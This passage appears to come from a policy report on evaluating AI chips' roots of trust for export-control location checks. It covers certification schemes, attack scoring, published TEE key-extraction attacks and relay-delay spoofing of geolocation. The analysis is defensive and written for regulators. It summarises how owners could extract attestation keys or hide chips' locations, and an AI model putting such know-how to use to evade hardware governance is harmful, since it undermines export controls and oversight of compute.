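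DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025) is closer to a root of trust. It covers a protected component that stores keys and identities inside a larger device and uses them on the device's behalf. Google and Samsung contributed to it, along with two test laboratories and the American and British certification bodies. The component must have an identity bound to its hardware and give no access to debug modes. If its firmware can change, it must authenticate updates and guard against rollback to older versions. Attestation is optional for conformance.

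The threats in this profile include probing and fault injection, which means disturbing a chip at a chosen moment to cause an error that the attacker can use. The requirement to resist physical attack is much narrower, covering attempts to extract data with extreme temperatures and abnormal voltages. A separate requirement is that the component stay in a secure state under "fault injections", without naming techniques such as lasers or electromagnetic pulses. The vulnerability analysis is again AVA_VAN.1.

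DSC-iTC explains why so little seemed necessary. The profile assumes that the device's holder will prevent prolonged, unsupervised physical access and have credentials revoked quickly after a theft, and it concludes that "the device owner is not seen as an attacker". Governance features need the opposite assumption, that the owner may be an attacker.

A vendor could use both profiles, because NIAP lets a laboratory leave out a component already evaluated under the DSC-iTC profile. This would avoid duplicated work, but the combined certificates would still assume a cooperative owner. Neither profile sets a maximum time for the product to answer a challenge, which a location check depends on.

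A vendor can't fix this by adding location requirements to its own security target. The DSC-iTC profile requires "exact conformance", which rules out extra requirements so that every certificate means the same thing. The regulator would therefore need a new profile, or an add-on that the technical community accepts. As a rough guide to how long that might take, NIAP's revision history shows that work on the platform profile started in November 2020 and the first version appeared 15 months later.

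### What a profile for location verification could require

The new profile would have to protect the device key, the firmware that uses it, the timing of the chip's replies, and the vendor's signing keys. The assumed attacker would be the chip's owner, who has unlimited access to it and can spend a stated budget and destroy a stated number of chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that location reports could also reduce the compliance burden on honest owners, so the tests should cover ordinary use as well as attacks. Six requirements would cover most of these needs.

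| Requirement | Attack it addresses | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip has its own device key, which never leaves the root of trust | The owner copies the key to a computer in an approved country | Try to extract keys from a fixed number of chips, and record what the first key cost and what each further key cost |
| Only approved firmware can use the key | The owner runs altered or outdated firmware that signs false replies | Load modified and old firmware, disturb the power and clock during start-up, and try every debug port |
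| Each reply is valid only for the server's latest random number | The owner records replies and reuses them | Replay old replies, and send repeated, malformed and interrupted challenges |
| The chip replies within a stated time that the owner cannot shorten much | The owner speeds up the chip to hide the delay from a greater distance | Time many replies on idle and busy chips, then repeat with the chips cooled and overclocked |
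| The key works only with its own accelerator | The owner leaves the security processor at the approved site and ships the rest | Move the security processor to other hardware, disable the computing part, and see whether valid replies continue |
| The vendor can withdraw trust from keys and firmware | Someone steals a signing key or exploits a known flaw | Inspect how the vendor handles its keys, then have it revoke a test key and a firmware version and check that the server rejects both |

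Two honest designs can both meet the timing requirement yet differ in how much distance they let an owner hide. Suppose a landmark server allows 5 milliseconds for signing and subtracts that from the measured time. An owner who gets the chip to sign in 1 millisecond gains 4 milliseconds, enough to hide an extra 400 kilometres. If another vendor's chip never needs more than half a millisecond, the server can allow only that much, and the owner can hide at most 50 kilometres. The profile should therefore set one signing-time limit for all vendors instead of letting them choose their own. Testing for relay attacks must cover the whole system, including the servers and the network, so a laboratory can't do it with only the chip.

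Fixed tests would be enough for replies and revocation. For key extraction and altered firmware, the profile should also require AVA_VAN.5, so that evaluators look for attacks that the fixed tests don't cover. The laboratory should then confidentially give the regulator its estimates of what those attacks would cost, so that the regulator can compare chips that have both passed. Laboratories already estimate something similar when they score attacks, so this should add little work.

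### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the American and Canadian standard, rates modules from Level 1 to Level 4 in several areas, including physical security, authentication and self-tests. A module's overall level is its lowest rating in any area that applies. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a *Modules In Process List* of modules awaiting certification. It includes entries from Apple marked "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall but Level 3 for physical security. A regulator who looked only at the overall level would miss the higher physical security rating.

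| Level | Physical protection | What the laboratory checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | That the parts are of standard commercial quality |
| 2 | An opaque coating or case that shows tampering | Whether attempts to open it leave visible marks |
| 3 | A hard coating or strong case; if the case has doors or covers, opening them erases the keys | Whether the protection resists removal and penetration, and whether the module stays safe at abnormal temperatures and voltages |
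| 4 | A coating that is likely to destroy the chip if someone removes it, or an envelope of sensors that erases the keys | Whether the module detects or survives intrusion, shuts down or erases its keys in abnormal conditions, and protects against fault injection |

The higher levels matter much more against a hostile owner, since Level 2 offers only tamper evidence. Level 4 modules are mostly specialised devices for storing keys, such as those that banks use. A sensor envelope around a whole accelerator would be difficult to build because it would have to let out hundreds of watts of heat. Protecting a small security processor to that standard is more realistic.

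Even Level 4 validation doesn't show how much effort an attack takes, which a comparison needs. The laboratory checks that the specified protections exist and work as described, but it doesn't have to report how many weeks or chips a skilled team would need to extract the key.

FIPS 140 has very good tests of whether a module performs cryptography correctly. A NIST server sends test inputs to the laboratory, the module computes the results, and the server checks them. Because the process is automated, every vendor faces much the same test. The number of tests can be large. Geomys' *Go FIPS 140-3*, an update from developers who maintain cryptographic software for the Go programming language, reports that the algorithm certificate for one version runs to 3,366 rows. The developers then had to wait for a separate certificate for the module's source of randomness before they could submit the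 module.

These tests would catch a chip that generates predictable keys or accepts forged signatures, and either flaw would defeat a location check. But they only check whether the module returns correct outputs for given inputs, so a chip that signs correctly can pass and still leak its key to someone who attacks the hardware.

Side-channel attacks show most clearly what FIPS 140 validation leaves untested. The attacker measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it computes, and works out the key from the pattern. FIPS 140-3 covers such attacks under "non-invasive security", but laboratories can test this area only with metrics that NIST has approved. NIST had approved none when the standard took effect, and certified modules' security policies through 2025 typically marked the area "not applicable". An international test method, ISO/IEC 17825, checks statistically whether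 measurements from the chip depend on its secrets. Until NIST adopts it or something similar, a vendor that works to reduce this leakage gets the same rating in this area as one that does not.

According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, new US federal business now requires an active FIPS 140-3 certificate, though agencies can keep using recently validated FIPS 140-2 modules in existing systems. Lawlor (2025), in slides from a test laboratory, gives 22 September 2026 as the date when all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates expired. The change gives regulators a single set of rules to compare against. But older hardware did not become weaker when its certificate expired, and the lack of a current one may only mean that the vendor chose not to pay for another certificate.

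### Which AI accelerators hold certificates

Nvidia's H100 appears to be the only data-centre AI accelerator with a publicly announced FIPS 140-3 certificate. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, published by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through validation, lists the certificate as number 5446, Level 2. It names the GPU as the validated product but does not describe the cryptographic boundary.

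The boundary matters because the H100 contains a smaller security processor, which the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* identifies as the GPU's internal root of trust. Before relying on the certificate, a regulator should check the module's security policy, which NIST publishes, to confirm that the boundary contains this processor, the device key and the attestation function. Even then, Level 2 would show only that physical tampering should leave marks, not that the H100 is hard for its owner to defeat.

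Nvidia has also submitted a security module for Vera, its newer server processor. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records that the module joined NIST's queue on 21 August 2026 and that its review began on 16 September. The module isn't on the list NIST published on 30 November. Modules leave the list when NIST certifies them, but NIST also keeps some entries hidden, so the module's absence doesn't show whether it was certified. A certificate for Vera wouldn't cover the AI chips attached to it.

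Other vendors have related parts in testing. NIST's *IUT List*, which covers modules still at a laboratory, had 226 entries on 28 November 2026. They included AMD's Versal, a reconfigurable chip, and two Amazon Nitro modules that, judging by their names, encrypt network and storage traffic. The main AI accelerators from Nvidia's rivals (AMD's Instinct, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Intel's Gaudi) were not on the list. NIST's *Modules In Process* explains that appearing on these lists is voluntary, so their absence is only weak evidence that nobody is testing them.

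So a regulator can't currently rank the vendors by FIPS certificate. Nvidia has one, but it provides little evidence about how well Nvidia's chips would resist a determined owner. The other vendors have no public certificate, which is even weaker evidence of how well their chips would resist attack.

### What evaluation costs and how long it takes

Neither scheme has an official total price, because vendors negotiate privately with laboratories and consultants. *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, by the market-analysis firm ABI Research, estimates that a FIPS 140-3 validation takes 18 to 30 months and costs $200,000 or more, including NIST's fees, the laboratory and consultants. That is a small sum for an accelerator vendor, less than the implied price of one server in the alleged smuggling plot described earlier. A Common Criteria evaluation at AVA_VAN.5 would probably cost more than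 a Level 2 validation because it involves much more expert attack work, but comparable public figures are scarce.

Time is the more serious constraint, as the H100 shows. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* dates the GPU's entry on the laboratory list to 22 February 2024. The same snapshot contains entries from July 2025, so the H100 spent nearly 17 months or longer at that stage, with NIST's review still to come. By then the H100 was more than three years old and Nvidia had released its successor, Blackwell.

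NIST's review used to add a very long wait. In February 2024 the queue was so long that the programme offered provisional certificates to modules submitted before that year, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. Only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation by then. Lawlor counted 236 modules in the process in September 2025, estimated that the programme had about 15 people handling them, and judged that the provisional certificates hadn't shortened the wait much. NIST aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by the middle of 2026.

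ABI Research's description of a wait of almost two years before a FIPS 140 review could begin is now out of date. On 30 November 2026 NIST had 181 modules in process, and only 13 of the 172 it displayed were waiting for a review to start. Nine of those had joined that stage within the previous five weeks. The other four, all solid-state drives from SK hynix, had been there for between 11 and 16 months.

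Most of the delay now comes after the review begins. In the same list, 71 modules were at the stage where reviewers and laboratories settle comments, and 52 of them were waiting on the laboratory. One of the 71 was a cryptographic software module from SafeLogic. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) gives its submission date as 19 May, so it had spent more than six months in the process after the laboratory finished.

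Some of the improvement may have come from lighter checking. Lawlor's slides mention a plan for "focused reviews" of certain modules, such as Level 1 software, to shorten the queue. A regulator using certificates to compare AI chips would need to know whether reviewers had examined each chip in the same depth, even when the certificates were at the same level.

Automation should help without that drawback. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), a group from NIST, test laboratories and technology companies, describe a project to make validation faster and more efficient. But in the tests that matter most against a hostile owner, people attack chips at a bench, which is much harder to automate than checking calculations and documents.

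The Chip Security Act would give exporters one year to comply. Writing a new protection profile could take that whole year, before any laboratory received a chip to test. A typical evaluation also takes longer than the time between accelerator generations, so each chip's certificate might come too late to affect most of its sales.

A better approach would be to evaluate the security processor separately and use it unchanged in several generations. DSC-iTC designed its profile so that vendors could reuse one evaluation across all devices with an identical component. Nvidia may already partly do this, since its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both contain a Foundation Security Processor, although two processors with the same name aren't necessarily identical. The laboratory would still have to test how each new accelerator connects to the processor, because an owner might be able to separate the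 two without extracting the key.

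## Laboratory attacks: applying the smartcard rating method to AI chips

The most direct way to find out how hard a chip is to defeat is to pay skilled people to attack it. European laboratories do this with smartcards, such as bank cards, and give each successful attack a score that determines which AVA_VAN level the product can pass. This is probably the closest thing to an established measure of how hard a chip is to attack. But the method was designed for cheap chips, and some of its assumptions fit badly when the attacker owns 50,000 expensive ones.

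### How the score works

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). It adapted them from SOG-IS for the EUCC scheme. Its web page for the method, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists version 2 as the applicable version, with a final text dated 16 December 2025.

The laboratory splits an attack into two phases. Finding the attack ("identification") covers all the work up to a convincing demonstration and produces a script of step-by-step instructions. Repeating the attack ("exploitation") means using the script on another copy of the product. ENISA assumes a different person does this and has everything the first attacker learned. The evaluators score both phases and add the points, though they often estimate the second phase instead of carrying it out.

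| Factor | Points for finding the attack / repeating it |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information 0/0; restricted information 2/2; sensitive design details 4/3; critical ones 6/5; the most closely held ("critical+") 9 for finding, and not practical for repeating |
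| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 chips 0/0; fewer than 30 1/2; fewer than 100 2/4; more than 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (finding only) |

A proficient attacker can follow a written procedure and adjust the settings, while an expert can invent or redesign an attack. Restricted knowledge is information the vendor shares under a non-disclosure agreement. The method grades equipment mainly by purchase price, as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000, and bespoke above that.

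Open samples are copies of the product on which evaluators can run their own test software or switch off some protections. They save a lot of time, but a real attacker might not be able to get one. The laboratory therefore scores the attack both without an open sample and with one, adding points to the second score for how closely the vendor guards such samples. The lower of the two scores normally counts.

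The total determines which attackers the product resists. A companion guide, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), covers products in protective boxes, such as payment terminals, and has its own points and thresholds.

| Attackers the product resists | Smartcard score | Security-box score |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
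| Enhanced-basic | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| Moderate | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | 31 or more | 35 or more |

The lowest-scoring attack decides the result. To pass AVA_VAN.4, which requires resistance to attackers with moderate attack potential, a smartcard must have no workable attack that scores below 25. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5. Evaluators can extrapolate from partial results when a full attack would take longer than that. The vendor may challenge the evaluators' scores, and the certification body decides if the two sides can't agree.

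### One attack on two equally protected chips

In this invented example, vendors A and B use identical security processors, and the same attack extracts the device key from both. Experts need a little over a month, 20 chips and specialised equipment to find the attack. A proficient technician can then repeat it on another chip in just under a week. The only difference is that A shares its design documents under a non-disclosure agreement while B publishes them.

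| Factor | Vendor A (finding + repeating) | Vendor B (finding + repeating) |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 5 + 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Access to samples | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Equipment | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **26 (moderate)** | **24 (enhanced-basic)** |

Vendor A could pass AVA_VAN.4 while vendor B fails, although the attack works equally well on both. A's advantage would disappear if its documents leaked. The scoring would therefore penalize a vendor for adopting an open root of trust such as OpenTitan, even though outside review might have made that design safer.

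ENISA states that evaluators need to take the cost of samples into account, but its points depend only on the number of samples. At the prices assumed earlier, $30,000 for an A chip and $15,000 for a B chip, 20 samples cost $600,000 for A and $300,000 for B. Both vendors get 1 point for them, as they would for 20 bank cards. One laboratory might ignore the price. Another might decide that $300,000 worth of chips is hard to obtain and move B up a row, raising its score by a point to 25. B would then fail AVA_VAN.4 at the first laboratory and pass at the second, even though they agreed on every fact about the attack.

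The number of chips a vendor expects to make can also change the result. When an attack needs too many samples, ENISA treats it as "not practical" and the product gets the top rating against that attack. For finding an attack, the limit is 2,000 samples or n/(1 + (log n)²), whichever is lower, where n is the number of products the vendor expects to make. A vendor that expects to make 20,000 chips has a limit of 1,025, while one that expects to make a million has a limit of 2,000. An attack that takes 1,500 chips to find would count as impractical against the small vendor's product, but would get only 3 points for samples against the large vendor's.

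This makes some sense for smartcards, because an attacker would struggle to collect that many cards unnoticed. But a smuggler with 50,000 of A's chips already has enough. Losing 2,000 would cost $60 million, or 4% of the stock.

### Choosing between the two scoring guides

An AI accelerator doesn't clearly belong under either guide, and the choice of guide can matter more than the difference between two vendors. Under the security-box guide, a fully operational sample adds 4 points, or 20 if the attacker needs more than ten samples. The 20 chips used to find the attack on A would add 20 points instead of 1. With the other factors rescored, the total comes to 44, well into the "high" range. If the team had needed only two chips, the total would be 30, or "moderate".

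The security-box guide expects most attacks on payment terminals to need only one or two samples, and evaluators must justify using more. Weighting samples so heavily is arguably more realistic for a $30,000 accelerator than for a bank card, but it could also reward a vendor simply for charging a lot or making chips that break easily. The regulator has to require the same guide for every vendor, whichever one it prefers.

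The security-box guide also rates the window of opportunity, adding points when an attacker risks being noticed. An attack by the chip's owner should get no points for this factor, because nobody is watching. Some of the attacks on the guide's list are very simple. ENISA mentions loosening glued covers and security stickers with a hairdryer, much as the alleged smugglers did with their labels.

### What changes with a large accelerator

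A laboratory that tries to extract a key by measuring an AI chip's power use only while the chip is busy could make it look much safer than it is. Nvidia's H100 can draw about 700 watts, and its security processor accounts for very little of that, so noise from the rest of the chip might hide the signal an attacker needs. But the owner can leave the accelerator idle, and the root of trust runs at start-up, before there is any AI work to do.

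ENISA gives an example of the same flaw in three different packages. The attack scores 18 if the package is easy to remove, 21 if another package sits on top, and 24 if the chip is glued to a second chip that it needs in order to work. The vendor gets the extra points only if it has declared that the package is part of the evaluated product.

The complicated packaging of large accelerators might add nothing to their rating. These accelerators usually combine processor dies and stacks of memory in one package, but the processor dies typically face downwards with their backs towards the heat sink, and ENISA generally rates access from an exposed back as low effort. ENISA also notes that countries haven't harmonised their methods for removing packages, so two certification bodies could rate the same accelerator differently.

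Twenty A chips for testing would cost three times ABI Research's $200,000 starting estimate for an entire FIPS validation. A laboratory with only five chips might avoid risky experiments and miss an attack that a smuggler would find. Vendors could supply chips that failed factory testing because of faulty computing units but still have a working security processor. This would cost them little and let evaluators break as many chips as they need.

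A smartcard chip is almost the whole product, while an accelerator depends on a circuit board, a host processor and their firmware. An attacker may be able to work through those parts without touching the accelerator, so a laboratory that scores only the chip could miss the easiest attack.

### Repeating an attack on thousands of chips

ENISA's method gives some weight to repetition. An attack that takes most of a day gets 1 point for time in the finding phase but 3 in the repeating phase. However, the repeating points cover only one more chip, and they rise much more slowly than the labour involved. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, defeating 50,000 chips takes 25 person-years at one hour per chip, 200 at eight hours and 1,000 at 40 hours. Attacks that take just under those times per chip get 0, 3 and 4 points respectively, so going from 200 to 1,000 person-years adds only one point.

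A class break can get the same score as an attack that needs work on every chip. Suppose finding a second attack on vendor A takes more than four months, experts in several fields, critical design information, up to 99 chips and bespoke equipment, which scores 26 points. The attack reveals a secret that all of A's chips share, and ENISA normally adds no points for repeating such an attack because the script already contains the secret. The total is therefore 26, the same as for the attack that takes a technician most of a week per chip. A smuggler with three chips would prefer the per-chip attack, but one with 50,000 would pay a great deal for the shared secret.

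The regulator can't distinguish these two attacks by their score, so it also needs the laboratory's cost estimates, split into the fixed and per-chip costs used earlier. The repeating phase should also be tested rather than estimated. A technician who hasn't seen the attack before could try the script on 20 fresh chips. If all 20 attempts succeed, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 86%.

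### Published attacks on servers

The best public test data comes from confidential computing, where researchers have attacked keys much like those a governance feature would use. Most of this work targets server processors from Intel and AMD.

In 2025, researchers at Belgium's KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack that used a custom-built module costing less than €50 to extract sensitive information from protected cloud servers. AMD responded in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that the attack fell outside its published threat model and that it planned no mitigation. WireTap, an attack from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, appeared at about the same time and defeated Intel's SGX protection on servers with an older type of memory.

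The WireTap researchers then extended their work to current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report spending less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand equipment. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with fully up-to-date status and could then sign false reports that passed the checks. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on one of AMD's newest server processors.

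An earlier estimate had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Under ENISA's price bands, that would make the equipment specialised, while a setup costing under $1,000 is standard and scores 4 points less. With rough guesses for the other factors, TEE.fail would score 22 under the old estimate and 18 under the new one, dropping from enhanced-basic to basic. The rating would drop because the researchers showed that the attack was much cheaper than people thought, even though the servers' protection hadn't changed.

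Chuang and colleagues also ran work without any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation, by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer. They didn't extract the GPU's own device key. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that Nvidia burns this key into the chip's fuses and destroys all other copies.

If a location check relies on the server processor's signature, an owner who has that processor's key could answer from any computer. If it relies on the GPU's own key, the reply still has to come from the real GPU, so TEE.fail alone wouldn't hide where the GPU is. The attack would, however, weaken any rule that depends on knowing which server the GPU is working in.

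Some attacks don't require physical access at all:

- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *Fabricked*, describe a software attack that can read and change a protected customer's memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. AMD learned of it in August 2025 and issued patches for three processor generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*.
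- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret of an AMD Epyc Milan processor. AMD derives the chip's attestation keys from that secret, including separate keys for different firmware versions. Anyone who has it could therefore probably make an outdated machine look updated.

An older attack shows why the need for physical access may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In 2021 Robert Buhren and colleagues disturbed the voltage of AMD's security processor and ran their own firmware on it. Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers* reports that the attack worked on three generations of chips. AMD had played down the risk because the attack required physical access. But TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely* reports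 Buhren's explanation that keys from one Epyc processor could help an attacker against others with the same microarchitecture. The attacker therefore needs physical access only to a processor they can buy, not to the one they are targeting.

These attacks don't give a regulator a ranking of AI chips. Published attacks on the roots of trust inside data-centre GPUs are much scarcer, perhaps only because fewer researchers have tried. Papers also tend to report the cost of the equipment but not how many months the team spent or how many other ideas failed, so a laboratory couldn't score most of these attacks without asking the researchers.

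### What "out of scope" means for a governance feature

Intel and AMD declined to treat TEE.fail as a flaw they had to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for its SEV-SNP protection and that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's existing position that such attacks are out of scope.

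Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against. The vendors can reply that they published the products' limits in advance, but that doesn't help a regulator who must treat the chip's owner as a possible attacker.

A known attack can remain usable for the life of the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it couldn't change the memory encryption in its current processors with an update. A regulator that had approved those chips before the attack became public would have to withdraw the approval or accept the weakness.

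Vendors also differ in which physical attacks they exclude. Nertney includes "basic" physical attacks in the H100's scope, such as devices attached to a server's memory, and excludes "sophisticated" ones. TEE.fail looks a lot like Nertney's example of a basic attack, yet it succeeded through server processors whose makers exclude physical attacks. If each security target followed the vendor's own threat model, the laboratory might score the attack for one vendor and ignore it for another. The regulator would have to write a single scope for all vendors and include the host processor wherever the governance feature depends on it.

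Vendors sometimes fix problems they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but began releasing mitigations in November 2025, nine months before it published the notice. A regulator would want vendors to commit to fixing such problems every time.

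After TEE.fail, some blockchain services that rely on these processors began checking that the hardware was in a trusted data centre, according to Chuang and colleagues. This fix is reasonable for a blockchain service but circular for an export rule that uses the chip's key to prove where the chip is.

### Whether laboratories agree with one another

Scoring depends so much on judgement that laboratories need a place to compare how they do it. For smartcards, this is the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), which Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, runs for SOG-IS. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* describes it as an industry-led group of certification bodies, laboratories, developers and users that publishes the rating method and advises on how to interpret it.

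ENISA's document reflects the group's work and lists attack types that every evaluation must at least consider. The public text omits the details and the scored reference examples, which are available from certification bodies. Withholding attack instructions makes sense, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether two laboratories applied the same examples in the same way.

The membership creates a conflict of interest too. Chipmakers understand the attacks very well, but they also benefit from a table that rates their products favorably. The group's director works for the chipmaker STMicroelectronics. Certification bodies are also members, which should limit the conflict. Vendors outside the group may also feel shut out. *組込システムに対するセキュリティ評価技術の研究開発*, a project summary from about 2010 by the Japanese national research institute AIST, called European control of the chip criteria a major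 barrier for Japanese companies. A group for AI chips would face the same complaint if Nvidia had a seat and a smaller rival didn't.

*Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes a group of attack experts open to any member of GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body. The group allows at most two people per member and requires a non-disclosure agreement. In PSA Certified (2024), a certification scheme for the roots of trust in connected devices, laboratories test each product for a fixed time, using a shared list of attacks. The fixed time makes comparisons between products fairer, although a determined owner could spend longer attacking a chip.

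The obvious way to measure agreement is to give several laboratories the same chip and compare their scores, but public results from such exercises are hard to find. The EU scheme has at least set entry requirements for evaluation laboratories, which it calls ITSEFs, for instance in ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of Hardware devices with security boxes* (2023). Such requirements can keep out incompetent laboratories, but two competent ones may still score an attack differently.

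Under the points table, if one laboratory thinks both phases of an attack need an expert and another thinks a proficient person could manage, their scores differ by 5 points. The whole enhanced-basic range covers only four scores, from 21 to 24, so this one disagreement could change a chip's rating. The same attack could also score lower on a chip evaluated later, because certification bodies can stop awarding points for the work of inventing a technique once it has become established.

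Statistical leakage tests look more objective, since the laboratory doesn't have to judge anyone's skill. In a common version of the ISO/IEC 17825 approach, the laboratory measures a chip's power use many times, half with a fixed input and half with random ones, and checks whether the averages differ. The test statistic is roughly

t = d × √N / 2

where N is the number of measurements and d is the difference between the averages divided by the noise. A chip typically fails if t goes above 4.5. Suppose d is 0.05. With 10,000 measurements t is 2.5 and the chip passes, but with 100,000 it is 7.9 and the same chip fails. If the noise doubles, t falls to about 4 and the chip passes even the larger test. A power-hungry accelerator could therefore pass because it is noisy, while an attacker could simply take more measurements.

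A chip that leaks nothing can also fail, because each measurement contains many points in time and the laboratory tests all of them. With 100,000 independent points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 49% unless the laboratory corrects for this or repeats the test. Carolyn Whitnall and Elisabeth Oswald found serious statistical problems in the standard's 2016 edition and questioned whether detecting leakage is enough to judge a device's security. Even a correct failing result shows only that a chip leaks, not how much work recovering the key would take.

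*CRESS* (Hepp, 2026) presents another way to score hardware attacks, specifically for reverse engineering. In six case studies, Hepp finds it more expressive than CVSS, the usual severity scale for security flaws. For comparing vendors, it would matter more whether different people gave the same attack the same CRESS score.

A regulator could commission the missing exercise, in which three laboratories would each attack the same two vendors' chips for the same number of weeks and submit their scores before seeing the others'. If their scores for a single chip differed by 4 points, the regulator could not use a 2-point gap between the vendors to judge which chip was stronger.

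## How location checks can be tested for spoofing

An owner can defeat a location check without opening the chip. Suppose a chip registered in Seoul is really in Qingdao. A small computer in Seoul can receive each challenge from the landmark server, pass it to the chip over a fibre line, and send back the signed answer. The signature is genuine, so only the extra delay can reveal the relay. A laboratory can measure how much delay can be added before the location check fails, and express it in kilometres. A distance is much easier to compare between vendors than a points score.

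### How delay limits distance

A challenge and its reply have to cover the distance twice, so if the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

c_f × t / 2

where c_f is the speed of light in fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. The limit is therefore 100 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. With several landmark servers, the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

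IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a think tank proposal, gives an example based on public internet measurements. Signals between Tokyo and Osaka take 4.665 milliseconds each way, so a chip in Tokyo that answers a server in Osaka must be within 933 km of the server. A circle of that radius around Osaka stops just short of China, though it includes part of North Korea, which IAPS considers an implausible place for such a fast connection. If somebody moves the chip to Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the radius grows to 4,848 km, so the result no longer rules out China.

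An owner can delay a reply, which enlarges the circle of possible locations, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one might come from a distant chip, a congested network or an owner who is delaying it on purpose. Slow replies are common. IAPS cites an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, roughly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which are nine times as far apart.

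AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that a deliberate slowdown would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. This only helps if the regulator acts on it, so the rule has to treat slow or missing replies as failures. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips can't respond while they are in transit or in a warehouse, so the regulator also has to decide how long a new chip may go without responding.

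Added delay can distort a location check more if the server estimates the chip's most likely position instead of setting outer limits on where it could be. IAPS cites experiments by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

Radio and laser links are faster than fibre and can approach the speed of light in a vacuum. If a server assumed that speed, 300 km per millisecond, nobody could beat the limit. But the circle for the Tokyo chip would grow to 1,400 km and include Shanghai, so its honest owner would fail the check. After some experiments with ping data, IAPS thought that the stricter rule might fail honest chips more than half the time.

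### The relay distance an owner can hide

Honest replies vary, so the server needs an acceptance threshold, T, that is slower than nearly all of them. Call the fastest honest reply T_min. A relay to a chip d kilometres away adds 2d/c_f to the round trip, so the fastest relayed reply passes if

T_min + 2d/c_f ≤ T

The longest relay that an owner can hide is therefore

d = c_f × (T − T_min) / 2

In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) use this formula to assess a location check they designed at Texas A&M University. Each millisecond between the fastest honest reply and the threshold lets a chip be about 100 km farther away and still pass. Variation in signing time therefore matters more than speed, and a chip that always takes exactly 50 milliseconds to sign is easier to check than one that takes anywhere between 2 and 10.

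Suppose vendors A and B use the same protocol with a landmark server next door, but B's security processor signs less predictably.

| Illustrative case | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest reply | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Acceptance threshold | 3 ms | 10 ms |
| Spread | 1 ms | 8 ms |
| Longest relay the owner can hide | 100 km | 800 km |

Both chips could hold the same certificate, because both sign correctly and pass the protocol's tests. IAPS puts Kaliningrad about 100 km from Gdansk and Qingdao about 600 km from Seoul. Chip A would be a borderline problem in Kaliningrad. Chip B could operate in Qingdao while appearing to be in Seoul, if the owner's fibre ran fairly straight.

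Giving both vendors the same threshold doesn't solve this. At 10 milliseconds, owners of A's chips could also hide a distance of 800 km, and at 3 milliseconds most of B's honest replies would fail. The common signing-time limit proposed earlier has to be strict enough to make B's vendor fix the processor. Within that limit, the server should use the tightest threshold each chip model allows.

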